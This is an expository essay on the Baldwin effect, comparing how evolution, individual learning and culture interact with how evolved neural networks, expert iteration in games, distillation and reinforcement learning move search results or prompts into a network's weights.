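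He explained this by saying that selection against ?s is weaker when individuals have help, since they can cope with more of them. That is probably not the whole explanation, because by a calculation like Harvey's, replacing one of 16 ?s with a 1 would still raise the fitness of an individual with help by about 40%. Hitch-hiking may also have contributed, because help allows children with many ?s to succeed early in the takeoff and spread those ?s through the population. When Belew added a low rate of mutation, the population converged even faster and reached as good a result as without culture.

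The extra ?s were useful when the right wiring changed. Belew altered several of the right connections every 25 generations. A population with neither culture nor mutation could not adapt. One with culture alone adapted to the first change but not to the second, which involved a position that had already become fixed. The population with both culture and mutation did best.

Belew also compared teaching one's own children with teaching random members of the next generation. Teaching two random pupils worked less well than teaching one's own children, because most random pupils had at least one 0 and could not use the help. Teaching 16 random pupils at a time worked better than teaching one's own children.

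These simulations show that help from the previous generation can delay genetic fixation, but they do not test whether culture works by trial and error. They represent the help as a single number that is the same at every position. The help is never wrong and does not build up over the generations. Belew acknowledged that such a uniform version of culture was "certainly wrong".

He also proposed that evolution follows the slowest changes, learning the fastest and culture those in between. He estimated that individual learning is perhaps a trillion times faster than human evolution. Culture comes last in Dennett's sequence because of what it makes possible, but it is in the middle by speed. A person can find out in an afternoon that a berry is edible, while a village's idea of what counts as food may take decades to change.

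### Copying still needs somebody to test

A 1989 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which Godfrey-Smith describes, shows why copying cannot replace learning altogether. In a population of learners, an imitator does better than everyone else because it gets the right behaviour without the fitness penalty of learning, so imitators spread. But the environment sometimes changes, and the more imitators there are, the more often they copy each other's outdated behaviour. Their fitness falls until it equals that of the learners, and the two types then coexist.

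At that point the population is no better off than before imitation appeared. In the model, a learner's fitness does not depend on how many others imitate, and at equilibrium imitators have the same fitness as learners. This result applies to imitators that copy blindly, so people who copy only what seems to work, or who test a custom when it starts to fail, could do better.

### Is learning really blind?

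Much learning looks guided rather than blind. A hungry castaway, for example, first tries whatever most resembles food at home. Campbell argued that the knowledge guiding such a search came from earlier blind trials, and that the search still involves blind trials wherever that knowledge runs out. The castaway may know that berries are often edible without knowing whether these particular ones are.

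Dennett had a further reason to want blind trials somewhere in the process. In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1974), he argued that psychology must not explain intelligence by assuming something intelligent inside the animal. Trial and error meets this requirement, just as natural selection explains the design of bodies without assuming an intelligent designer.

The dispute has lasted partly because the two sides mean different things by "blind". Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, proposed describing each idea by how likely it was to occur, how useful it turned out to be and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. On this account, blindness is a matter of degree, and the castaway's first choice of berry is partly blind.

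Classical conditioning is harder for Campbell to explain as trial and error. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food without trying out any actions. Godfrey-Smith describes a simple mechanism for this kind of learning, in which nerve cell A makes cell C fire while cell B happens to be firing too. The link from B to C strengthens until B can make C fire by itself. The brain has then recorded a connection between two events without producing variants or rewarding the best one.

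The island's rodents may learn in this way. Nausea already makes an animal avoid food, and the smell of the berries could come to predict nausea. Godfrey-Smith suggests this might explain why nematode worms avoid food that has made them ill. Natural selection presumably built the mechanism, as Campbell's first answer requires, but his second answer fails if the mechanism contains no blind trials.

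Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* defends the weaker position that eliminating bad variants leads to improvement whether or not foreknowledge guided them. This is easier to accept, but it gives up Campbell's claim that all new knowledge begins blindly. The chapter *Universal Selection Theory* treats that claim as testable, since discovering a non-selective process could refute it. Classical conditioning seems to be such a process.

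It is less clear whether creative thought works by trial and error. Cziko suggests that Köhler's chimpanzees tried out several ways of seeing the problem during the pause until one worked, but nobody observed those trials. Gabora (2013), who discusses Picasso's *Guernica*, objects that each sketch changes the standard by which an artist judges the next, so the sketches do not compete under a common standard.

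The Baldwin effect can occur whether learning happens through random guessing, guidance or conditioning, because all three can alter selection on genes.

### Does culture keep what works?

Culture can change without any test of what works, as when a village loses a recipe because the only cook who knew it dies. Campbell could reply that his theory covers only changes that improve fit, so aimless change doesn't count against it. Killeen (2018) objects more broadly in *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors*, arguing that kinds of selection other than Darwin's and Skinner's play a much larger part in shaping species and behaviour than readers may appreciate, and that non-Darwinian forces also pervade culture.

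Selection in culture may also favour the wrong things, as Campbell himself came to stress. He pointed out that ideas vary, compete and spread in the Appalachian churches his relatives attended just as they do in science, so this process cannot show that the surviving ideas are true. He also wrote that Portuguese is not adapted to Portugal, since Romanian would do as well there with a dozen or so borrowed words for gathering cork. A village might likewise keep a taboo on a harmless berry because people who break it lose friends. If everyone avoids the berry, the villagers never learn that it is safe.

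### A tower or a network?

Dennett called his sequence a tower, with each floor resting on the one below. Godfrey-Smith thinks the lower floors are roughly right if classical conditioning is given its own floor between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures. A 2013 review of learning in invertebrates found classical conditioning in almost every major group of bilaterally symmetrical animals, and in one sea anemone. Reports of animals learning from the consequences of their own actions were patchier, including bees, crabs and crickets but not spiders or wasps, which can be classically conditioned. Some of these gaps may exist only because nobody has run the right experiment.

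Above that level, the tower no longer forms a single sequence. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can learn by copying, though neither is very social or is known to test actions in its head. Bees can map their surroundings, learn abstract relations such as "larger than" and copy each other, but they probably do not reason about causes. Social learning therefore did not need Popperian thought to evolve first, and it almost certainly evolved several times. Godfrey-Smith draws the later abilities as a network in which paths split and sometimes rejoin.

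Dennett (2019) replied to a different critic that he wanted to keep evolution gradual while marking plateaus in it. That aim fits a rough classification better than a strict order of ascent. The branching barely affects the comparison of what each layer tests and where it stores the result, because a tortoise that copies another tortoise still gets its solution from another animal's brain, whether or not it can think ahead.

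## What happens when artificial networks both evolve and learn?

When networks both evolve and learn, selection usually produces faster learners. It can also make innate whatever their tasks have in common, but in recent experiments the networks have still had to learn the rest of the behaviour.

### An outer loop and an inner loop

Researchers usually simulate the Baldwin effect by putting one loop inside another. The outer loop evolves the weights that networks start life with, and the inner loop trains each network from those weights. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, used a version that works roughly like this:

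1. Create a population of networks with different starting weights.
2. Copy each network and train the copy on a task for a fixed number of steps of gradient descent. Do this for several tasks, going back to the starting weights each time.
3. Score each trained copy on its task and add up the scores.
4. Throw away the trained copies. Choose parents from the networks with the best totals, and give their children the parents' starting weights with small random changes.
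5. Return to step 2 with the children.

The starting weights correspond to genes. Training affects which networks become parents, but a child inherits nothing that its parent learned.

A Lamarckian version differs in step 4, where the children receive the trained weights. This is easy in a program whose genes are the starting weights, because the trained weights can be copied directly into the genes. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that it becomes very hard if each gene influences many connections, because the program has to work back from traits to genes.

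### When does it help to pass on what was learned?

Where it is possible, Lamarckian transfer saves each generation from repeating its parents' training, but it can also lead a population away from the best solution. Whitley, Gordon and Mathias showed this in 1994 with a misleading problem on strings of four digits. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) explains that the 1994 study used an infinitely large population and limited learning to a single step uphill. On some problems of this kind, the Lamarckian population and a population without learning both ended on the same lower peak, while the Baldwinian population reached the highest one.

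An invented example with simpler numbers shows how this can happen. The string 1111 has the highest fitness, but among all other strings, each additional 1 lowers fitness. Learning can change one digit.

| 1s in the string | Fitness without learning | String after learning | Fitness after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0000 | 9 |
| 1 | 6 | 0000 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | One 1 left | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1111 | 10 |
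| 4 | 10 | 1111 | 10 |

Suppose all 16 possible strings are equally common at first, strings become parents in proportion to their fitness, and mating thoroughly reshuffles the digits. Without learning, the share of 1s falls from 50% to 44% in one generation and keeps falling, so the population ends up at 0000.

With Baldwinian learning, the share of 1s rises to 51% and keeps rising, because strings with three 1s are now as fit as 1111. This equal fitness also slows the rise towards the end, which is the hiding effect again.

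Under Lamarckian inheritance the fitnesses after learning are the same, but the share of 1s falls to 45% and the population again ends up at 0000. Each learner makes the best change available to it, but ten of the 16 strings lose a 1 this way, which moves them away from 1111, and only four gain one. Their children inherit these changes.

Benito and colleagues compared the methods on larger problems, also using strings of digits instead of networks. One task was to choose as many points as possible from a diagram without choosing any two joined by a line. On one set of large diagrams, the Baldwinian method found 42.1 points on average, the Lamarckian method 37.8 and evolution without learning 30.7. On another set, the Lamarckian method did slightly better than the Baldwinian, with 37.1 points to 36.9. The two methods were almost equal on a second task, which was to divide the points into two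 groups with as many lines as possible between them.

In the first task, "learning" only removed points until no two of those left were joined. A Lamarckian child therefore inherited a selection that its parent had already cut down, while a Baldwinian child could still use the points its parent had removed. This may explain much of the Baldwinian advantage.

Benito and colleagues also proved that, on misleading problems made of blocks of digits, longer blocks steeply increase the number of rounds that Lamarckian evolution and evolution without learning need. For Baldwinian evolution, longer blocks don't change how fast the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. If the steps of learning count too, the ranking of the methods for short blocks depends on how the programmer implements learning, but Baldwinian evolution is still fastest once the blocks are slightly longer.

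Results for networks conflict. *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks* cites work by Ku and Mak on recurrent networks, which feed some of their output back into themselves. In that work, Lamarckian transfer improved the search, but the Baldwinian method did not.

Fernando and colleagues found that whether Lamarckian or Baldwinian evolution works better can depend on how similar the tasks are. They evolved networks to control a simulated cheetah, and each network went through ten episodes in its lifetime. In one experiment, the cheetah had to run at a target speed that rose by 0.2 after each episode. Lamarckian networks did best, followed by Baldwinian ones, and networks that could not learn did worst. In another experiment, the cheetah had to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. The Baldwinian networks could do both, but the Lamarckian networks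 only ran backwards and did worse than a population that could not learn.

The Lamarckian and Baldwinian networks in these experiments differed in more than what they inherited. The Lamarckian networks also kept their weights from one episode to the next, while the Baldwinian networks went back to their starting weights before each one. Weights learned for running at a speed of 1.0 are a good starting point for running at 1.2, but weights learned for running backwards are a bad starting point for running forwards. The Lamarckian networks might therefore have done well on the first task and badly on the second even if they had passed on nothing they learned. The second experiment also had only five runs: two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one without learning.

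### What evolves in the starting weights?

In a simpler experiment by Fernando and colleagues, networks had to reproduce a sine wave after seeing ten points on it. The waves differed in height and position, so a network that could not learn could at best produce the average wave. Each network took five steps of gradient descent on each of 25 waves, and selection depended on its errors at ten other points.

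After 20,000 generations, the evolved network produced a sine wave before it had seen any points. Five steps of training then fitted this wave to the one in the task. Selection had made the general shape innate because all the tasks shared it, but the network still had to learn the height and position. This is partial assimilation, as in the rats that are born ready to link illness with taste.

In the experiment with alternating directions, each network also inherited its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The Baldwinian populations evolved high rates of 0.005 to 0.01, while the rates in the Lamarckian populations fell to 0.00001. Selection did not favour removing learning from the Baldwinian networks, because no fixed way of running could succeed in both directions.

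Fernando and colleagues also tried to imitate the question marks of the 1987 model by letting each network inherit a list that marked every weight as fixed or open to learning. The list did not improve learning or final performance.

Finn, Abbeel and Levine had introduced a related method in 2017, called model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. It also looks for starting weights from which a network can quickly learn new tasks, but it uses gradient descent in the outer loop instead of selection. Let θ be the starting weights. One step of training on task i changes them to

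θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ),

where L_i is the loss on that task and α is the learning rate. MAML looks for the θ that makes the average of L_i(θ_i′) as small as possible. It therefore judges the starting weights by the loss after training, just as the Baldwinian method does. To improve them, it needs the gradient of that loss with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this gradient is

(I − αH_i) ∇L_i(θ_i′),

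where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of L_i at θ, and I is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets accounts for the way a change in the starting weights also changes the training step. Each further step of training adds another factor of this kind, so the calculation soon becomes too expensive.

MAML is not Lamarckian in the simple sense, because it does not copy the trained weights into the next set of starting weights. It isn't the Baldwin effect either, because it computes how to change the starting weights instead of selecting among random variants. Evolution needs only the final scores, so it can handle long training and settings that gradient descent cannot adjust, such as yes-or-no choices. On the sine waves, the evolved networks did about as well as those trained with MAML, although Fernando and colleagues say that MAML needs less data in simple cases.

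The amount of training also affects how much evolution improves the starting weights. Keesing and Stork studied this in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* by evolving networks that recognised handwritten digits. According to Fernando and colleagues, both too much and too little training slowed evolution. After a lot of training, a network could do well from almost any starting weights, so selection for better starting weights was weak. With very little training, learning hardly smoothed the fitness landscape. Evolution was considerably faster when the number of training steps varied at random, because selection then always favoured networks that needed less learning.

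### Where does the goal of learning come from?

The programmers supplied the scores that these networks learned from, but an animal has to judge its own success. Hinton and Nowlan pointed out in a footnote to their 1987 paper that learning only works if an organism can recognise the right wiring, or at least tell when its wiring has improved. This ability therefore has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They added that some innate traits may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors learned to achieve.

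For example, a desert animal might be born with a liking for cool places and learn to find them under bushes. If its distant descendants run to the nearest bush from birth, without having to learn that bushes give shade, their ancestors' goal has become a fixed habit.

Ackley and Littman let goals evolve in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Each of their simulated organisms had an action network, which controlled its behaviour, and an evaluation network, which rated how good its situation was. When this rating rose, the organism became more likely to repeat what it had just done. It inherited the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network, so both its goals and its first behaviour could evolve. Birth and death rates depended on what the organisms did in their simulated world, rather than on values set by the programmers. Evolution and learning together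 worked better than either alone.

Ackley and Littman then studied the history of one successful population in detail. They thought the Baldwin effect helped explain why the population lasted so long, and that a process they called shielding helped explain why it died out. In shielding, one part of an organism works so well that selection no longer removes faults in another part.

Shielding could happen in two ways in organisms like these. If organisms learn well, the hiding effect can let harmful mutations build up in their action networks. If they already behave well at birth, they hardly need their evaluation networks, so mutations can build up there instead. Eventually the evaluation networks may reward harmful actions, and learning then makes good innate behaviour worse. In the desert example, animals that run to bushes from birth could lose their liking for cool places without harm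 at first. But descendants that came to prefer heat would learn to leave the shade.

Selection on the goal that made a behaviour's assimilation possible could therefore weaken once the behaviour is fully innate. One population's history cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to examine an organism's goals as well as its behaviour.

An evolved population can also fail because its learners pursue the wrong goal from the start. When Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) rewarded simulated agents only for gaining energy, the agents learned to stop mating and the population died out. Once they also rewarded mating, populations that learned could survive, but learning then hid badly adapted agents from selection.

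### Does faster learning count as assimilation?

Evolution can make a behaviour easier to learn without making any of it innate. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta and colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated creatures. Offspring inherited a body plan but had to learn from scratch how to control it. Over the generations, the bodies became easier to control, so later generations learned the same behaviours earlier in life than their ancestors had.

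Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found an even clearer separation between the two. They used a Baldwinian algorithm like the one above to evolve networks that had to learn which attributes belong to which items. The items fell into groups, such as plants and animals, or birds and fish. A network that had not evolved needed an average of 1,597 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn the task. After 4,000 generations of evolution, a network needed only 148.

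The evolved networks were no better at the task before training, and their loss at that point stayed level or rose over the 4,000 generations. The same thing happened in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 time steps before any further training, compared with 6.9 for an untrained network. Networks that used only gradient descent or only evolution reached the maximum of 1,000 time steps.

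Evolution had still changed how the balancing network behaved. Its choices between left and right were more consistent than chance would predict, and they matched those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict. So it had some innate tendencies in the right direction, but they did not help it balance the pole.

These results support the first half of the Baldwin effect, in which selection spreads better learners. The second half, in which learned behaviour becomes innate, was unlikely because Midler and Pan Vazquez scored the networks only after training. A network that produced the right answer before training would have scored no higher than one that had just learned it, so the need to learn reduced fitness little or not at all. Hinton and Nowlan's individuals, by contrast, lost fitness with every guess.

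It is also unclear how much of the faster learning was due to selection. Midler and Pan Vazquez compared the evolved network with one that had not evolved. Over thousands of generations, random mutations can make weights larger, and larger starting weights can speed up learning on their own. A population with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would help separate the two causes. Evolution also took four thousand generations of training to save about 1,450 epochs, which is worthwhile only if many later networks can start from the result.

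In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) warn that dividing a network into layers that evolve and layers that learn does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect. They simulated up to 10,000 cells competing for space and energy, each with its own network. In one condition, the first layer evolved and the later layers learned during the cell's life. The programmers had chosen this division in advance, and Ge and Cheng say that researchers would need separate experiments to show what causes what. The conditions with learning reached higher fitness during training than evolution alone, but the winners of later contests depended heavily on which networks Ge and Cheng had saved. They had only three training runs for each condition.

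To show the Baldwin effect, researchers would have to compare populations with and without learning and find that learning changed which inherited weights selection favoured. To show assimilation, they would also have to switch learning off in networks from later generations and find that these could still do what their ancestors had to learn. A higher score after training would not be enough, because it could come from better learning, better innate behaviour or both.

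Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, likewise says that a full demonstration would require tracking assimilation over hundreds of generations, and does not claim to have provided one. The agents adjusted their networks during games of chess and evolved between games for 50 generations. At first, learning made separately evolved populations more alike in how often they agreed with a standard program about the best move. From generation 34, the populations that could learn differed more from one another than those that could not. By the end their variance was 2.36 times as high, but the evidence for this difference is weak because one statistical test gave a P value of 0.041 and another gave 0.367.

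Even an experiment that ran for much longer might not find assimilation. Downing, in *Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect*, considers this second stage hard to reconcile with behaviour that neural networks control. One reason may be that such networks don't meet Mayley's condition that similar behaviours must come from similar genotypes. If genes only give general instructions for growing a network, there may be no small genetic change that produces the connections an animal would otherwise learn. The problem should be smaller where the genes are the starting weights. In the experiments by Fernando and colleagues and by Midler and Pan Vazquez, a simpler explanation for the lack of assimilation is that the tasks kept changing or that learning did not reduce the final score.

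## Does training a network on the results of its own search reproduce the Baldwin effect?

Training a network on the results of its own search has a similar outcome to the Baldwin effect but works differently. Search finds solutions that the network would rarely produce on its own, and after training the network can often produce them without searching, much as a learned behaviour becomes innate. But training writes the search results directly into the weights, so the process is Lamarckian transfer rather than the Baldwin effect.

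### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version of this training expert iteration and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player places stones to connect two opposite edges of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. The "expert" is a slower program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates thousands of continuations from the same position, runs more of them for moves that are turning out well, and then picks the move it has explored most.

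1. Let the apprentice play against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. Run the expert's search from each position and record how often it explored each move.
3. Train a new apprentice to predict these records from the position alone.
4. Build a new expert that uses the new apprentice's probabilities to decide which moves to explore first.
5. Return to step 1.

The first expert ran 10,000 simulations for each move without a network. After training on the expert's choices, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. Anthony and colleagues then added the apprentice's probabilities to the search, and this new expert beat the old one in 97% of games. The network halved the search speed, but using the extra time to double the old expert's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

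Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training. An apprentice that copies a fixed expert is unlikely to become much better than that expert, but here the expert improves whenever the apprentice does.

The apprentice's strength also depends on what it copies from the search. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict only the move that the search picked, and another to predict how much the search explored each move. Each network failed to predict the search's choice in about 47% of positions, yet the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.) The second network had learned which mistakes were minor, because the search explores two moves about equally if they are similarly good.

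### How much did AlphaGo Zero's network absorb?

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, developed the same method independently for Go. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and knew only the rules. Its network gives a probability p_a for each move a, and a forecast v of the game's result, where −1 is a loss and +1 a win. During training, each search ran 1,600 simulations. The loss was

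l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the actual result, π_a is the probability that the search gives to move a, and θ stands for the weights. The first term improves the forecast, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third discourages large weights, by an amount that the constant c sets.

Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 20% and a bad one 80%, but the search reverses these figures. The second term is then 1.33. If training makes the network's probabilities match the search's, the term falls to 0.50, its lowest possible value here. The next search then starts with 80% on the good move and can spend more of its simulations on the moves that follow it.

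Silver and colleagues compared the complete program, after 40 days and 29 million games of training, with its network alone, which played its most probable move. The program was rated 5,185 and the network 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a wide gap, the network would beat the program in about one game in 200,000.

However, the network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015. Without searching, the network would therefore win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan with search. It had learned a great deal, given that it started from random play.

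The gap of 2,130 points also overstates how much the network failed to learn from its search. Even if the network learned to match its current search exactly, a new search using that network would usually be stronger still, so a gap would remain until searching no longer improved the network's choices.

### Chess without search

A cleaner test uses chess and a fixed teacher. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without examining the opponent's possible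 replies.

They also tested networks from AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and from Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program. The table gives ratings from their tournament. In the first row, the player with search is the Stockfish version that supplied the estimates. In the other rows, it is AlphaZero or Leela Chess Zero running 400 simulations per move.

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gap |
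|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 2,711 | 412 |
| AlphaZero, rating each resulting position | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero, rating each resulting position | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

In each row, the player with search would score more than 90% against the one without it. The gap was far larger in Go, but the games and the amounts of search differed, so the figures are not comparable.

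The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for its teacher. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not simply memorised them. In fast games on the website Lichess, it was rated 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people, unlike programs, tend to resign when they are clearly losing.

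It was also bad at finishing games it had nearly won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, and the network kept no record of the plan it had been following. It sometimes switched between winning plans, and occasionally failed to win. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move in some overwhelmingly winning positions, so the player still used some search.

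The design of a network limits how much search it can absorb. A search can run for longer on a difficult position, but information passes through the network's layers only once for each move it rates. Ruoss and colleagues built smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The four-layer network solved 41% of the puzzles, the eight-layer network 80% and the sixteen-layer network 81%, with no further gain at 32 layers. The number of layers is not the only factor, since the two-layer network solved 55%, more than the four-layer one.

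Better network designs can absorb more of what search finds. BT4, a newer network from the Leela project, plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

### From a hundred attempts to ten

A language model can search by writing many attempts at a problem while a separate program checks the answers. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

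1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If training on the successful attempts raises the chance to 10%, then ten attempts are enough for 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The next search can then reach harder problems. Suppose another problem needs some of the same steps, and one attempt in 10,000 solves it. At first, 100 attempts have a 1% chance of solving it. If training on the easier problem also raises the success rate on this one to 1%, 100 attempts will probably solve it, and the model can then train on that solution too.

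In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called STaR, for "self-taught reasoner". A model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the method keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer. For questions the model gets wrong, the method gives it the answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. It then trains the original model on all the reasoning it has kept, without the hints, and repeats the process with the improved model. Its weakness is that it checks only the final answer, so it also trains the model on faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly.

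A model can learn from another model's reasoning in the same way. TheSequence (2026), an AI newsletter, describes how the company DeepSeek used its large model R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek filtered them for correctness and readability, then trained smaller models to predict the text. The smaller models became much better at competition mathematics.

But a model trained in these ways still has to write out its reasoning each time. It is more like an animal that has become a better learner than one born with the behaviour.

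In 2024, Deng, Choi and Shieber trained a model to multiply by writing out every step, then removed the steps from its training examples a few at a time, starting from the beginning, until only the question and answer remained. Trained this way, GPT-2, a small model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. Models trained only on questions and answers failed on numbers longer than four digits.

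This is closer to genetic assimilation than the other methods are, because the model needs the written steps at first and later works without them. Removing the steps gradually probably helped for the same reason that partial dislikes helped the island's rodents. At each stage, the model had to do only a little more of the calculation internally, and the remaining steps guided the rest.

### Moving a prompt into the weights

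Training can also make a prompt unnecessary. Suppose a model answers better when a page of advice comes before each question. A copy of the model can learn to give the same answers without the page. If c is the advice, x a question and y an answer, training adjusts the copy's weights θ to reduce

KL( p_θ₀(y | c, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) ),

where θ₀ are the original weights, which stay fixed. This quantity measures how far the copy's probabilities are from those of the original model with the advice, and it is zero when they agree exactly. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic used this method, which they called context distillation, on a prompt that made a model more helpful and honest.

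Leaving the advice in the prompt would be simpler, but according to the forum post *What if parameter updates were text*, which proposes training of this kind, no single piece of advice suits every task. Each task would need its own text, and more complex skills would build on simpler ones, so the training would combine many updates. The post reports no experimental results.

Inferences that models draw from a prompt can also be used as training data. A model trained on the sentence "Anna is Ben's mother" may fail to answer who Anna's son is, though it answers easily when the sentence is in its prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues had models draw such inferences and added them to the training data. The trained models could answer more questions of this kind without the relevant information in the prompt.

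In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two main ways to improve a language model after its initial training: reinforcement learning, which trains the model on rewards, and on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer and a teacher supplies the teacher's own probabilities for each word or part of a word. Wang and colleagues call the feedback in reinforcement learning coarse by comparison, since a single reward may cover an entire answer. When the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, the method is called self-distillation.

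### Is it an engineered Baldwin effect?

The phrase "engineered Baldwin effect" fits what happens to the behaviour. Without search, a network may almost never reach a reward, like the individuals in the 1987 model that could not guess. Search lets the network reach the reward, and the network later produces the successful behaviour without searching.

Expert iteration, which trains a network on the results of its own search, produces results that look Baldwinian, but its mechanism is Lamarckian, so the term "Baldwin effect" does not fit it. Turney noted that the outcome of the Baldwin effect can look Lamarckian, although ordinary natural selection produces it.

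A truly Baldwinian version would let many slightly different networks play with search, then breed from the winners' original weights. However, the hiding effect would weaken selection. Suppose the search always finds the best move in a certain position. A network that gives this move a probability of 20% then plays as well there as one that gives it 90%, so selection favours neither.

AlphaGo Zero's loss does differ between the two networks, because it depends on how closely the network's own probabilities match the result of the search. If the search gives the best move a probability of 100%, the loss is 1.61 for the first network and 0.11 for the second. Training therefore favours the second network even if search has no disadvantage, whereas assimilation in animals requires learning to have one.

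Anthony and colleagues gave their network new random weights before each round of training, so only the search's recorded choices passed from one network to the next. This is more like teaching than inheritance, and resembles what Baldwin called social heredity. AlphaGo Zero had a small element of selection, because a new version replaced the old one only if it won a match between them. But gradient descent had already trained the new version on the search results before the match.

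### Why a network can do what an animal cannot

Lamarckian transfer in an animal would require working back from a learned behaviour to the genes that would produce it. Hinton and Nowlan described the relation of genes to learned behaviour as "a very complicated, non-linear, stochastic function", and thought finding the right genetic changes would be very hard even if the desired behaviour were known.

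The same difficulty can arise in computer programs. Turney evolved strings of digits that influenced how another program built decision trees, which sort cases by asking a series of questions about them. Getting from a string to a tree was easy, but he knew of no method for finding the string that would produce a given tree.

Gradient training avoids the inversion, because it approaches the right weights in many small steps. For each step, it only has to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. In a network like AlphaGo Zero's, the last layer gives each move a score s_a, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. For the part of the loss that compares the network with the search, the chain rule gives

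∂l/∂θ = Σ_a (p_a − π_a) ∂s_a/∂θ.

In the earlier example, the network gave the good move 20% and the search gave it 80%, so p_a − π_a is −0.6. Gradient descent therefore changes the weights to raise this move's score. For the bad move the difference is +0.6, so its score falls.

The training program can calculate ∂s_a/∂θ because it has access to every operation between the weights and the scores. It treats π_a as a fixed target, so it does not need the details of the search. An animal has no known way to make the equivalent calculation for its DNA.

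The transfer from search to network is Lamarckian but approximate, because gradient descent may not find weights that reproduce the search exactly, as the gaps in the chess table show.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more likely to use abilities it already has. In the usual method for mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

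Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but that the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it has a 60% chance of solving the first and no chance of solving the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 1% to 30%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

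*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises other evidence for this view. In the Qwen family of models, training on a single example or even with random rewards produced most of the usual improvement. Random rewards can hardly teach a model mathematics, so they must have brought out an ability it already had.

Zhu and colleagues then ran their own test on Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a thinking stage, where they first write long reasoning. They trained the models only with this stage turned off. The largest model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers also became nearly three times as long and used words such as "wait" ten times as often. The model seemed to be recovering the habits of its thinking mode, in which it had scored 74% before training.

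To test this, the researchers multiplied the change that training had made to the weights. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72%. The model also began writing the marker that ends a thinking section without having started one. In another test, they identified a small part of the network's internal activity that distinguished the two modes. Replacing this part in the trained model with the original model's values removed 75% of the improvement.

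This is good evidence that most of the improvement in these models came from existing abilities. It does not show where those abilities came from, since earlier training had produced the thinking mode. The experiments also covered only one family of models, with two attempts at each competition problem.

Other researchers disagree that reinforcement learning adds so little. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that, after longer training on a wider range of tasks, a model solved some problems that the original never did, however many attempts they gave it. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to judging models by their final answers alone, because a model with many attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, models did better after reinforcement learning than before it, even with many attempts.

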